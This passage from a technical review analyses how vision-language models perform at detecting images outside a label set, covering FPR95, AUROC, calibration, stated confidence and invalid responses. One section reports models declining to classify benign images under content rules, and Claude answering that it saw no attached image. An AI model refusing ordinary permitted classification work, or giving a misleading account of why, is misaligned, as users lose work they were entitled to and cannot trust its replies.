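InternVL2-76B had an FPR95 of 44.46% on the smaller sample and 100% on the main sample of 23,031 queries. It accepted about the same share of outliers in both. The FPR95 differed because the share of listed images it accepted changed, and that share happened to be close to 95%.

On the smaller sample, the model's results imply that it accepted 366 of 385 listed images, or 95.06%. FPR95 is measured at a threshold that accepts at least 95% of listed images, and 366 is the lowest number that qualifies. If the model had rejected one more, the threshold would have had to drop to 0, the only other score. Every image scores at least 0, so FPR95 would have been 100%.

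On the main sample, FPR95 no longer shows how many outliers the model accepted, but ECE helps to recover the number. With two-valued scores, confidence matches accuracy for correctly classified images, where both are 1, and for listed images that the model rejects, where confidence in the listed classes and accuracy are both 0. Only images assigned to the wrong listed class add to ECE, so ECE is their share of the listed images, and adding it to accuracy gives $a$. On the smaller sample, this gives 89.09 + 5.97 = 95.06%, the same as the calculation from AUROC.

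| Test of InternVL2-76B | Listed images accepted (calculated) | Outliers accepted (calculated) | FPR95 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sample | 95.1% | 44.5% | 44.46% |
| 5,707 shared queries | 96.4% | 50.4% | 50.44% |
| Main sample | 93.8% | 45.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR10 | 93.3% | 4.7% | 100% |

The CIFAR10 result is the most misleading. InternVL2-26B had an FPR95 of 4.77% and the larger model 100%, although by this calculation the two models accepted almost the same share of outliers. InternVL2-26B had the much lower FPR95 because it accepted 98.1% of listed images, above the 95% that the metric requires.

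GLM-4v also had an FPR95 of 100%, but it was much further from the limit. If its scores were two-valued too, it accepted about 73% of listed images and 17% of outliers on the main sample. It wrongly rejected many listed images, while InternVL2-76B accepted more of them but also far more outliers. Neither their identical FPR95 values nor their similar AUROC values show that the two models make opposite kinds of error.

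Two-valued scores also complicate comparisons with OpenCLIP, whose similarity scores vary continuously. On the 5,707 shared queries, OpenCLIP had a higher AUROC than InternVL2-76B but a worse FPR95 (63.06% against 50.44%), so InternVL2-76B was the better detector for a user who wants to keep about 95% of listed images. OpenCLIP's advantage in AUROC comes from other thresholds, where it can rank images that InternVL2-76B gives the same score. AUROC therefore reflects both how good a model's verdicts are and how finely it grades them.

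### The effect of the softmax

The extreme scores might come from the scoring formula rather than the models. The softmax turns differences between stated confidences into ratios, which can be enormous when confidences run from 0 to 100. For the centipede photograph, GPT-4o gave 80 to the rejection option and 45 to the highest listed class. At a temperature of 1, that gap of 35 becomes a ratio of $e^{-35}$, about 6 in $10^{16}$, so the score for this hesitant answer would be indistinguishable from that of a flat rejection.

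Whether this happened depends on the unreported temperature, but the calibration results of Kim and colleagues limit the possibilities. A model's average score can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE. GPT-4o's accuracy was 89.78% and its ECE was 2.42, so its average score on listed images was at least 87.4%. Now take the most confident answer possible, with 100 for one class and 0 for the 200 other options. Its score is

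$$\frac{e^{100/\tau}}{e^{100/\tau}+200}$$

which only reaches 87.4% if $\tau$ is below about 14. If the researchers had first divided the confidences by 100 and then used a temperature of 1, no score could have exceeded 1.3%, and ECE would have been close to 90.

Even at a temperature of 14, the centipede photograph scores only about 5%, so the softmax removes much of the hesitation that GPT-4o expressed in that answer. The softmax can't be the main cause of InternVL2's yes-or-no behavior, because its stated confidences were already extreme. InternVL2-26B stated 99.99 for a tree frog and 100 when it rejected the bucket. No rescaling can recover gradations from an answer of one 100 and 200 zeros. GPT-4o's published answers also include values such as 98.75 for a bald eagle and 99.99 for rejecting some purple flowers, so its hesitation about the centipede may not be typical.

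The softmax affects ECE more than AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a tiny difference between two scores is enough if they are stored as different numbers. In standard double precision, a score less than about $10^{-16}$ below 1 is stored as exactly 1, so confident acceptances tie. Near zero, much smaller differences are preserved, and $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-40}$ are stored as different numbers.

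Small differences between scores may explain why LLaVA-v1.6 doesn't fit the formula. LLaVA accepted about 7% of listed images, so with two-valued scores its AUROC could not have exceeded 53.4, yet it reached 59.26 on Textures. Some of its answers gave 100 to the rejection option, while others gave it 99.99 and every other class 0.01. Both are rejections, but the second kind scores slightly higher, so part of LLaVA's AUROC may come from accidental differences in formatting.

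### Calibration on listed images

Most ECE values on ImageNet200 were low, although models that answer with near certainty might be expected to have poor calibration. The last column below gives the AURC that a model would have on average if its answers were in random order, calculated as its error rate multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | AURC in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
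| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 87.41% | 2.39 | 21.95 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | 89.78% | 2.42 | 18.64 | 102 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 88.84% | 3.09 | 30.66 | 112 |
| GLM-4v-9B | 69.41% | 3.24 | 87.57 | 306 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 2.45% | 4.40 | 887.86 | 976 |
| InternVL2-76B | 88.30% | 5.52 | 75.25 | 117 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.06% | 7.20 | 78.10 | 139 |
| InternVL2-26B | 90.22% | 9.01 | 92.98 | 98 |

A model with high accuracy can easily have a low ECE, even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. InternVL2-26B's AURC of 92.98 is barely better than the 98 expected from a random order, so its confidence was almost no help in finding its mistakes.

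LLaVA's ECE is lower than InternVL2-76B's, although LLaVA correctly classified only 2.45% of images from the listed classes. It rejected most of the others, and a rejection is scored as zero confidence in the listed classes. Zero confidence in a wrong answer counts as perfect calibration. LLaVA's confidence in its answer of "none of these classes" was usually near 100, and its ECE would have been close to 97 if calculated from the confidence in the answer it gave. For the same reason, GLM-4v had the lowest ECE on CIFAR10, at 0.59, with an accuracy of 35.96%.

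GPT-4o's confidence was useful. Its AURC was less than a fifth of the random value, so most of its errors were among its less confident answers. OpenCLIP did about as well. Its AURC was 3.3 higher than GPT-4o's when the two models were scored on different sets of images, but only 1.2 higher, at 19.81, when Kim and colleagues restricted OpenCLIP to the images with valid responses from GPT-4o. That gap is small compared with the variation between samples, since GPT-4o's own AURC was 10.14 on the smaller sample.

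These results are weak evidence of how well a model detects outliers. GPT-4o and OpenCLIP had almost the same ECE on listed images, yet GPT-4o accepted far fewer outliers at the 95% threshold. Calibration on listed images concerns whether the model has picked the right name. A detector's confidence must also fall when no name on the list is right, and ECE doesn't test this because it was calculated without such images.

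### Stated confidence in newer models

In later studies, newer models answered a question about an image and stated a single confidence in their answer. This is simpler than giving 201 ratings, but the models were still overconfident.

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, on several sets of questions. The models reasoned step by step before answering. The table shows results for two of the sets: MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and MathVision, which has mathematics problems with diagrams. ECE is again multiplied by 100.

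| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 4.7 | 56.0% | 11.1 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 17.4 | 52.4% | 32.7 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 24.5 | 51.0% | 44.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 32.1 | 43.0% | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 39.2 | 40.8% | 58.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 55.1% | 38.7 | 34.2% | 61.7 |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this calculation, GPT-4.1's average confidence was about 97% on both sets, although its accuracy was 22 points lower on the second. InternVL3's was 94% on the first and 96% on the second. These models stated nearly the same high confidence regardless of difficulty, so their ECE rose because their accuracy fell. This also explains why their ECE is much higher than GPT-4o's 2.42 on ImageNet200, where the questions were easier.

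The exception was o3, which was less confident on MathVision, the harder set. Its average confidence must have been at most 67% there and at least 69% on MMMU-Pro. Xuan and colleagues attribute the better calibration of o3 and o4-mini to training that lets them use images in their reasoning. But the two models differ from the others in many other ways, and o4-mini was still badly overconfident on MathVision, so the comparison can't show whether this training is the cause.

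Xuan and colleagues also presented the same problems as either images or text. InternVL3's ECE was 41.2 with images and 19.8 with text, and GPT-4.1's was 21.6 with images and 13.1 with text. Part of this gap probably reflects lower accuracy with images, since a constant confidence looks worse when more answers are wrong. The pattern was reversed for o3, whose ECE was 3.7 with images and 8.1 with text.

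*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) is closer to outlier detection because it required a verdict on each item. People and four models judged whether items of legal evidence were real or synthetic and rated their confidence. The models' average ratings ranged from 6.4 to 6.8, near the top of the scale, compared with 5.18 for people. Higher confidence went with lower accuracy in all four models. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when its rating was 5, but only 29% when it was 7. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 66% to 21%, and Gemini-3-Flash's from 72% to 55%. GPT-5.1 gave a rating of 7 in 776 cases and 5 in 156.

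A threshold on such ratings would make matters worse, because it would keep the answers most likely to be wrong. The result may depend on the task, since a model that tends to confidently call synthetic items real would show this pattern even if its confidence were informative on other tasks. Still, the result shows that newer models' ratings remain clustered near the top of the scale and that a high rating can mean an answer is more likely to be wrong.

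### Training models to state better confidences

Models' stated overconfidence can change, and researchers have tried to reduce it through training. One approach teaches a model to state less confidence when an object is unclear. In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) located the object a question referred to and added noise only to that part of the image. They paired each image with a target confidence, from 100% for no noise to 0% for the most noise. The number of noise steps rose in proportion as the target fell. They trained models to state the target, then to prefer it to its opposite, such as 80% over 20%.

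They report better calibration with no loss of accuracy on two benchmarks that test whether models report objects that aren't there. However, the targets are a convention, because 60% in the training data stands for a certain amount of noise, not a 60% chance of being right. This training also addresses a different problem from outlier detection. A sharp photograph of a caracal contains no noise, and a model can see the animal clearly even though its name isn't on the list.

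*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) uses whether a model's answers are right to train both its answers and its stated confidence. The model first describes the image and states a confidence in the description, then reasons and states a confidence in the reasoning. Its confidence in the answer is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer and penalizes the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

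No labels exist for whether a description is correct, so the researchers estimated correctness from the model's behavior. They hid 80% of the image patches and measured how much the model's token probabilities changed. A large change suggests the description depended on the image. They combined the size of this change with how concentrated the probabilities were, and trained the visual confidence to match the result.

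Training on 12,000 examples lowered the average ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B from 42.1 to 9.8 across 13 benchmarks. Some of this drop came from better answers, since average accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. If the model had kept its original confidence of roughly 94%, the higher accuracy alone would have brought ECE down to about 21.

The improvement in AUROC is better evidence that the confidence itself became more useful. In this study, AUROC measures whether right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones, and it rose from 52.4 before training to 76.3 after. The untrained model's confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, even where its calibration looked excellent. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge, it had an ECE of 2.2 but an AUROC of 58.4.

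### Whether confidence follows the reasoning

A better match between confidence and accuracy doesn't mean that the model checks its work before it states a number. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-VL and on versions of it that Xiao and colleagues had trained. They replaced one part of the model's written answer (the description of the image, the reasoning or the final answer) and measured how much the distribution of its stated confidence shifted.

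In the 4B model, replacing the description left the confidence nearly unchanged in about 40% of comparisons before training and 82–90% after. Replacing the final answer did so in 58–72% before training and 78–89% after. The reasoning had more influence, as replacing it left the confidence nearly unchanged in 18–23% of comparisons before training and 34–48% after.

The researchers also hid parts of the model's reasoning from it. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more of the text, up to three quarters, then rose when they hid all of it. On average across ten benchmarks, hiding all the reasoning lowered the untrained 4B model's confidence by 4.3 points but raised the trained model's by 1.2. Training reduced ECE from 43.2 to 11.6.

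Hesitation in the text had little effect on confidence either. The untrained model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 22.5% of its answers and the trained model in 57.2%. Yang and colleagues compared the confidence just before each phrase with the confidence after the sentence containing it. The two differed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 78.5% of cases for the untrained model and 49.0% for the trained model. The trained model's confidence changed more often, but it didn't fall consistently.

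Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could achieve low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without examining the particular answer. That fits their results, but the trained models also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This improvement may come directly from the image and the question, which were still available to the model when its reasoning was hidden. The experiments show that the stated confidence depends little on the written reasoning, but they do not show that the confidence is uninformative. Most of the questions were mathematical, and all the models tested were built on Qwen3 language models.

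Models don't seem to make good use of the image either. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, found that as they added noise to the important part of an image, accuracy fell sharply but confidence computed from token probabilities stayed almost constant.

How calibration training affects outlier detection is still unknown. Xiao and colleagues rewarded models for confidence that matched the models' accuracy on questions with a correct answer. A model trained this way might give a caracal low confidence under every listed name, or carry over the high confidence it learned on easy photographs of animals. A test would need both outliers and images of the listed classes, and it should record the model's confidence in those classes separately from its confidence that none of them applies.

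## Refusals, broken formats and names not on the list

The results so far cover only the answers that Kim and colleagues could score. If a program can't extract a consistent prediction and set of ratings from a reply, the image is usually excluded. This removed 3,342 of 23,031 images for GPT-4o and 4,516 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so both models' results depend partly on how the evaluation treats those images.

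### Six types of failure

Kim and colleagues sort the failures into six types. A model may predict a class other than the one it rated highest (a mismatch), leave out some ratings, break the required format, refuse to identify the image, name a class that isn't on the list, or rate the same class twice. The table gives the count of each type for the main sample.

| Model | Mismatch | Missing ratings | Wrong format | Image not identified | Out-of-list answer | Class rated twice | Valid responses |
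|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 105 | 1 | 2 | 3,225 | 10 | 0 | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 | 1 | 0 | 2,550 | 1,940 | 0 | 80.4% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 1,558 | 0 | 0 | 208 | 71 | 22 | 91.9% |
| InternVL2-76B | 212 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 353 | 42 | 97.4% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 775 | 0 | 0 | 1,419 | 339 | 0 | 89.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 6,533 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71.6% |
| QWEN-VL-Chat | 180 | 2,937 | 13,160 | 0 | 7 | 5,857 | 0.5% |

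When GPT-4o gave an invalid response, it was almost always because it did not identify the image, while QWEN-VL-Chat rarely followed the required format and gave only 107 valid responses. InternVL2-26B gave 8,595 invalid responses, but the researchers do not break them down by type.

Some of the discarded answers still contained a usable verdict. In one mismatch, the model predicted "great white shark" but rated "hammerhead" 100. The classification is unclear, but both names are on the list, so the model accepted the image either way. The score formula uses only the ratings, so a program could have scored this answer. A mismatch between a listed class and "none of these classes" would be harder to interpret, and the study doesn't report how many there were. This matters most for Gemini and LLaVA, because mismatches account for most of their failures.

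### How much the prompt helped

Kim and colleagues started with a basic prompt that described only the task and the rejection option, then added the other parts one at a time. The full prompt reduced InternVL2-76B's failures from 1,280 to 147 on the smaller sample of 4,170 queries.

| Prompt | Mismatch | Missing ratings | Out-of-list answer | Class rated twice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 193 | 886 | 201 | 0 | 1,280 |
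| Plus a sample answer for a listed image | 18 | 731 | 100 | 0 | 849 |
| Plus guidelines | 10 | 493 | 128 | 0 | 631 |
| Plus a sample answer for an outlier | 26 | 34 | 79 | 8 | 147 |

Most of the improvement came from answers with missing ratings, which fell from 886 to 34. The researchers repair these answers by entering 0 for each missing class, so they don't have to discard the images. Excluding these answers, the total number of failures fell from 394 to 113, a reduction of 71% rather than nearly 90%.

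Out-of-list answers were harder to prevent. They rose from 100 to 128 when the researchers added guidelines expressly forbidding them, and the full prompt still produced 79.

### When a failed answer is a correct rejection

An answer outside the list breaks the prompt's rules, but it may show that the model recognized what the image shows. One discarded answer was "basketball player". The label set contains "basketball" and "baseball player" but not "basketball player", so if the photograph showed a basketball player, the model had correctly identified an outlier and the evaluation gave it no credit.

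This could matter for Claude, which gave 1,940 out-of-list answers. Outliers make up 90% of the sample, so if those answers were spread evenly, about 1,750 would be for outliers. The study doesn't report the actual number. Counting every out-of-list answer as a correct rejection would be too generous, because when an image's class is on the list, such an answer is either a mistake or a different name for the right class.

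Refusals are also ambiguous. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini declined to classify some images that they treated as inappropriate, while the open models classified them. Kim and colleagues found such images only in SSB-Hard and show two examples, labeled "undies" and "uzi". GPT-4o replied to both that it couldn't help. Claude replied to the underwear photograph that it saw no image attached, which a program could easily mistake for a failed upload.

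This kind of refusal results from a content rule and doesn't show whether the image belongs to a listed class. The same rule could also block images from listed classes such as "assault rifle" and "revolver", although the researchers report no such case.

Content rules probably don't explain most failures to identify an image, because these failures occurred in every collection, including photographs of surface textures. Kim and colleagues suggest that proprietary models are more conservative and decline when uncertain. However, the prompt already tells a model to choose "none of these classes" if it isn't sure, and GLM-4v, an open model, also failed to identify 1,419 images. The researchers call such failures rare for Claude, yet they count 2,550, or 11% of its queries.

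### Who loses the unanswered images

If models declined more often when an image was unfamiliar, the failures would help to detect outliers. Kim and colleagues write that each type of failure occurs uniformly across the collections. Readers can check this for the smaller sample, where the paper reports the number of valid responses both overall and for outliers.

| Model | Listed images without a valid response | Outliers without a valid response |
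|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 of 400 (6.5%) | 492 of 3,770 (13.1%) |
| InternVL2-26B | 92 of 400 (23.0%) | 1,534 of 3,770 (40.7%) |
| InternVL2-76B | 15 of 400 (3.8%) | 99 of 3,770 (2.6%) |

GPT-4o was twice as likely to give an invalid response to an outlier as to an image from a listed class, and InternVL2-26B was nearly twice as likely, but InternVL2-76B showed no such pattern. For the first two models, an invalid response is weak evidence that the image is an outlier, and scoring only valid responses discards that evidence.

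Treating every invalid response as a rejection would raise InternVL2-26B's AUROC from 63.1 to 66.6, by the formula for two-valued scores. The model would reject 57% of outliers instead of 27%, but accept 77% of listed images instead of 99%. The published result may understate how many outliers the model recognized, but without a breakdown of the invalid responses, nobody can tell how many were sensible.

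### GPT-4o's results with every image counted

Users need a decision for every image, but only 85.49% of GPT-4o's responses were valid, so evaluating it requires an assumption about the rest. One option is to treat each invalid response as a rejection, which is correct for outliers and wrong for listed images. A harsher option is to count every invalid response as an error, treating outliers as accepted and listed images as rejected.

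The published results for the main sample don't show how many of the 3,342 invalid responses were for listed images, so the first two rows below assume that 14.5% of responses in each group were invalid. The last two rows use the actual split in the smaller sample. The rows for outliers keep the threshold that accepts 95% of the listed images with valid responses.

| GPT-4o | Valid responses only | Invalid counted as rejection | Invalid counted as error |
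|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample, accuracy on listed images | 89.8% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Main sample, outliers accepted | 23.5% | 20.1% | 34.6% |
| Smaller sample, accuracy on listed images | 90.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Smaller sample, outliers accepted | 19.3% | 16.8% | 29.9% |

Under either assumption, GPT-4o's accuracy on listed images falls below OpenCLIP's 87.4%. Assuming an even spread probably overstates the drop on the main sample, since GPT-4o failed less often on listed images in the smaller sample. Even in the smaller sample, it correctly classified only 339 of all 400 listed images.

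Invalid responses affect FPR95 more than AUROC. FPR95 is measured with at most 5% of listed images rejected, but in the smaller sample 6.5% of them have no valid response. If those images get the lowest possible score, FPR95 rises to 100%. AUROC falls from 89.85 to between about 86 and 88 if invalid responses count as rejections, depending on how they rank against GPT-4o's valid rejections. It falls to 73.0 if every comparison involving an image without a valid response counts against the model.

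The published results for the main sample don't allow the same calculation, because AUROC and accuracy over all images depend on the missing split. They also don't show how OpenCLIP would perform at a threshold that keeps the same share of listed images as GPT-4o does when its failures are counted. Kim and colleagues released the individual responses, so other researchers could work out both, and could also test a combined system that uses OpenCLIP whenever GPT-4o gives no usable answer.

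### The cost of long answers

Asking for 201 ratings makes each answer long as well as fragile. Kim and colleagues list GPT-4o prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At those prices, an exchange of the length they estimated for InternVL2-76B costs about 0.7 cents for input and 1.0 cent for output, or $70 for 4,170 queries, which is close to their actual bill. Replies consisting of one class name would have cut the bill to about $29.

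Running the full benchmark of 94,908 images would cost about $1,700 with GPT-4o and $5,200 with Claude at the same rates. Answers also get longer as the list of classes grows. At nearly ten tokens per class, a list of 1,000 classes would require roughly 9,600 tokens per answer, most of them used to report zeros.

In *Revisiting MLLMs*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested how well generative models classify images, and tried two free-text formats before abandoning both. When they asked for the main object without giving a list, models tended to name common categories, such as "person" for a photograph that ImageNet labels "bikini". Listing every ImageNet class name made the prompt more than 10,000 tokens long, which was too long for some models. Models that could accept it, such as LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, often gave long replies even though the prompt asked only for a name, and sometimes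 made things up.

A person or another language model must decide what answer such a reply gives before it can be scored. If a reply describes a wild cat and mentions that it resembles a leopard but gives no class as its answer, a program that searches for listed names will record "leopard", while a careful reader might record a rejection.

### Multiple choice avoids the problem

Liu and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions with 26 options, one for each letter of the alphabet, and asked for only the letter. This simplifies scoring, but limiting the options also makes classification easier. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on ImageNet was 99.5% with four options and 97.4% with 26. Replacing the random wrong options with the 25 most similar class names lowered accuracy to 95.1%.

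Liu and colleagues gave contrastive models the same 26 candidates. Across four general datasets, Qwen2-VL averaged 95.0%, about the same as SigLIP's 95.1% and above the 93.0% of OpenAI's CLIP. On six datasets of finer categories, such as bird species and car models, it averaged 91.2%, between CLIP's 85.6% and SigLIP's 93.0%. The older LLaVA-1.5 averaged 75.3% on the general datasets and 47.1% on the finer ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that recent generative models can match contrastive ones at classification, contrary to earlier findings.

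Much of the improvement came from the language model. Replacing Vicuna-1.5 with Qwen2 in LLaVA-1.5, while keeping the same image encoder, raised general accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. A second test gave the two language models only text. InternVL2-76B described each ImageNet photograph without naming the object, and the language models chose the matching name from 26 options. Qwen2 was right 90.7% of the time and Vicuna-1.5 70.7%. Some errors that look like poor vision may therefore come from poor knowledge of what names mean, which would also make it harder to judge whether any name on a list fits the object.

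These questions always included the right answer, so high scores on them aren't evidence that a model can reject outliers.

### Out-of-list answers with 1,000 classes

By March 2026, models could accept much longer prompts, and Kisel and colleagues compared three tasks in which the same models classify ImageNet photographs. In the closed-list task, the prompt lists all 1,000 class names and the model must choose one. In the open task, the model names the object freely, and a text encoder converts its answer and the class names into vectors to find the nearest class. In the multiple-choice task, the model chooses from four options.

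The format had a large effect on accuracy. On 625 images with the original labels, GPT-4o scored 99.6% on multiple choice with random wrong options, 90.7% with wrong options that another classifier often confused with the right one, and 74.7% with the full list. On the larger set of 31,250 images, it scored 75.4% with the closed list and 70.9% on the open task. A list doesn't help every model, since Qwen3-VL scored 63.9% with the closed list and 68.7% on the open task.

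Models also gave out-of-list answers when given the closed list, despite instructions to use only the names provided. The 1,345 images for which the study's annotators found no correct label are outliers by the label-set definition, although the study wasn't designed to test outlier detection. The last column below is calculated with the formula for two-valued scores, counting an out-of-list answer as a rejection.

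| Model | Out-of-list, all images | Out-of-list, images with a valid label | Out-of-list, images with no valid label | AUROC (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 4.8% | 16.4% | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.5% | 9.9% | 24.2% | 57.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 26.8% | 26.1% | 42.5% | 58.2 |

All four models gave answers outside the list more often when no name on it was right, and GPT-4o did so more than three times as often. But GPT-4o still gave a listed name to 84% of the images that had no valid label, so out-of-list answers alone make a poor detector. The prompt contributed to the high share of listed names by forbidding other answers and offering no rejection option.

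Many out-of-list answers weren't attempts to reject the image. Of GPT-4o's, 35% contained only part of a listed name, for example "keyboard" instead of "computer keyboard", and another 3% were alternative ImageNet names. Only 6% were statements such as "I don't know". The remaining 55% were grouped as generally wrong, a category that could include correct names for objects that aren't on the list. Qwen3-VL never abstained.

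The number of images per request can also affect the rates. The researchers sent GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL ten images at a time. On the 625-image sample, Qwen3-VL gave 61 out-of-list answers with ten images per request and 28 with one, so its overall rate of 10.5% may be about twice what a user sending single images would see. GPT-4o gave 23 in both cases.

Asking for a class number instead of a name eliminated out-of-list answers for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, but accuracy fell from 74.2% to 70.2% for GPT-4o and from 64.2% to 48.0% for Qwen3-VL.

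### Why matching stray names hides outliers

Kisel and colleagues didn't want to count "keyboard" as wrong when the list contains "computer keyboard", so they applied the matching step from the open task to out-of-list answers on the closed list. Measured against the original labels, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.4% for GPT-4o, from 63.9% to 66.7% for Qwen3-VL and from 43.4% to 52.7% for LLaVA-OneVision, which gave out-of-list answers most often.

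Matching each answer to the nearest name on the list is reasonable for classification, where every image should belong to a listed class. In outlier detection, it discards evidence that an image is unfamiliar. If a model answers "caracal" and the list contains "leopard" but not "caracal", the nearest name might be "leopard". Matching would then turn a correct identification into a false acceptance.

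Kisel and colleagues report that this step found a correct class for 554 of GPT-4o's 1,647 out-of-list answers, or 34%. That total includes all 220 out-of-list answers for images with no valid label, because they count any answer to such an image as correct. Without these images, the success rate falls to 23% for GPT-4o (334 of 1,427) and from 39% to 32% for Qwen3-VL.

Some of the gain from corrected labels comes from a scoring rule that gives every model full marks on images with no valid label. Without those images, GPT-4o's corrected accuracy is 81.6% instead of 82.4%. Generative models gained the most from the corrected labels, from 6.0 points for GPT-4o and 7.9 for Qwen3-VL to 10.8 for PaliGemma 2. Contrastive models gained three to four points, and classifiers trained on ImageNet hardly changed. Part of the gain is real, because the new labels correct mistakes and credit a model for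 naming any of several objects in a photograph.

Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck images whose original label seemed wrong, and the annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's answer in about half the cases. They could see that answer among the suggestions, but not which model it came from, so it may have influenced them. Still, an answer that an automatic check marks as wrong can describe the image better than its label does.

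A detector could still match names to the list but require a minimum similarity. "Keyboard" would then count as "computer keyboard", while a name far from everything on the list would count as a rejection. Near outliers would remain difficult, because a species can have a name very similar to that of a listed relative.

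## Accepting a wrong option when the right one is missing

Multiple-choice questions avoid most formatting failures, but Liu and colleagues' questions always included the right answer, so a model could score well by picking whichever name fit best. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) removed the right answer and tested whether models still accepted a wrong one. The final version appeared in July 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

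### Three ways to break a question

The researchers started from MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, and discarded those that GPT-4 could answer from the text alone. They altered the rest in three ways. In the example below, the original question is how many cows are in the picture, which shows three, and the options are two, three, four and eight.

| Alteration | Name in the literature | Example | Questions |
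|---|---|---|---|
| Answer removed | Absent answer detection (AAD) | Same photograph and question, with the options two, four and eight | 820 |
| Options replaced | Incompatible answer set detection (IASD) | Same photograph and question, with the options happy, sad and angry | 919 |
| Image replaced | Incompatible visual question detection (IVQD) | Same question and options, with a photograph of an empty kitchen | 356 |

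People then checked the altered questions and dropped any that still had a defensible answer. For the third alteration, the researchers also left out questions such as "Which caption fits the image?", because these suit almost any picture.

Removing the right answer from the options while keeping the photograph comes closest to outlier detection, where a caracal is an outlier if its name isn't in the label set. The remaining options are usually of the same kind as the missing one, so the task resembles detecting near outliers. Replacing the options is more like detecting far outliers, because none of the new options is close to the right answer. Replacing the image has no counterpart in classification, because the question of which class an image shows makes sense for any photograph.

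A reply counts as a rejection if it amounts to "none of the above" or "I cannot answer". For the first two alterations, naming the removed answer also counts, so a model that replies "three" to the altered cow question gets credit. Kim and colleagues would have discarded that reply as an out-of-list answer.

### Dual accuracy

Each altered question is paired with its original. A model passes the pair only if it answers the original correctly and rejects the altered version, and dual accuracy is the share of pairs it passes. A model that rejects everything fails every original, and a model that always picks an option fails every altered question, so both score zero. The researchers also repeat each question with the options rotated through every position, and the model must be right every time.

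If $s$ is the accuracy on original questions and $u$ is the share of altered questions that the model rejects, dual accuracy $D$ must lie within these limits:

$$\max(0,\;s+u-1)\;\le\; D\;\le\;\min(s,u)$$

With no hint that rejection was possible, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 80.2% of the original questions and rejected 52.3% of those with the answer removed. It did both for 45.6% of pairs. So when it solved the original, it rejected the altered version only 57% of the time.

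Dual accuracy can rise while a model becomes less useful. In *CLIP-UP*, Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025) told the open model Ovis2-16B to reply that it couldn't answer if an open-ended question lacked the necessary information. The model then rejected 94.4% of unanswerable questions, up from 12.2%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 69.6% to 29.4%. Its dual accuracy still rose from 8.7% to 26.6%, so dual accuracy has to be read alongside accuracy on answerable questions.

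Unlike AUROC, dual accuracy is based on a single decision rather than a score, so there is no threshold to adjust. Ordinary classification errors also lower it. If a model calls a bald eagle a tree frog when both names are on the list, accepting the image is correct for outlier detection, but the pair still counts as failed under dual accuracy.

### The best prompt differs by model

Miyai and colleagues tested 22 models with three prompts. The first gave only the question and its options. The second added a rejection option and told the model to answer directly with a letter. The third told the model to reject the question if every option was incorrect or the image was irrelevant. They made the same additions to the original questions, so a prompt that made a model reject too often lowered its dual accuracy.

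Each cell below gives dual accuracy in percent for no hint, the added option and the instruction, in that order.

| Model | Answer removed | Options replaced | Image replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 / 57.8 / 59.3 | 56.1 / 68.9 / 68.0 | 65.2 / 69.4 / 66.0 |
| GPT-4V | 52.4 / 50.5 / 56.5 | 60.2 / 65.6 / 60.8 | 62.4 / 61.2 / 58.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.8 / 49.0 / 52.3 | 57.7 / 65.8 / 60.5 | 69.1 / 71.9 / 68.3 |
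| InternVL2-40B | 43.5 / 55.9 / 67.9 | 45.0 / 59.8 / 75.7 | 42.7 / 56.2 / 80.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 28.5 / 56.0 / 34.0 | 30.1 / 66.3 / 56.5 | 28.4 / 58.7 / 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.2 / 49.0 / 58.5 | 46.1 / 70.0 / 70.4 | 71.1 / 74.7 / 79.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 50.5 / 29.9 / 55.1 | 48.9 / 22.6 / 61.8 | 55.3 / 50.6 / 72.5 |
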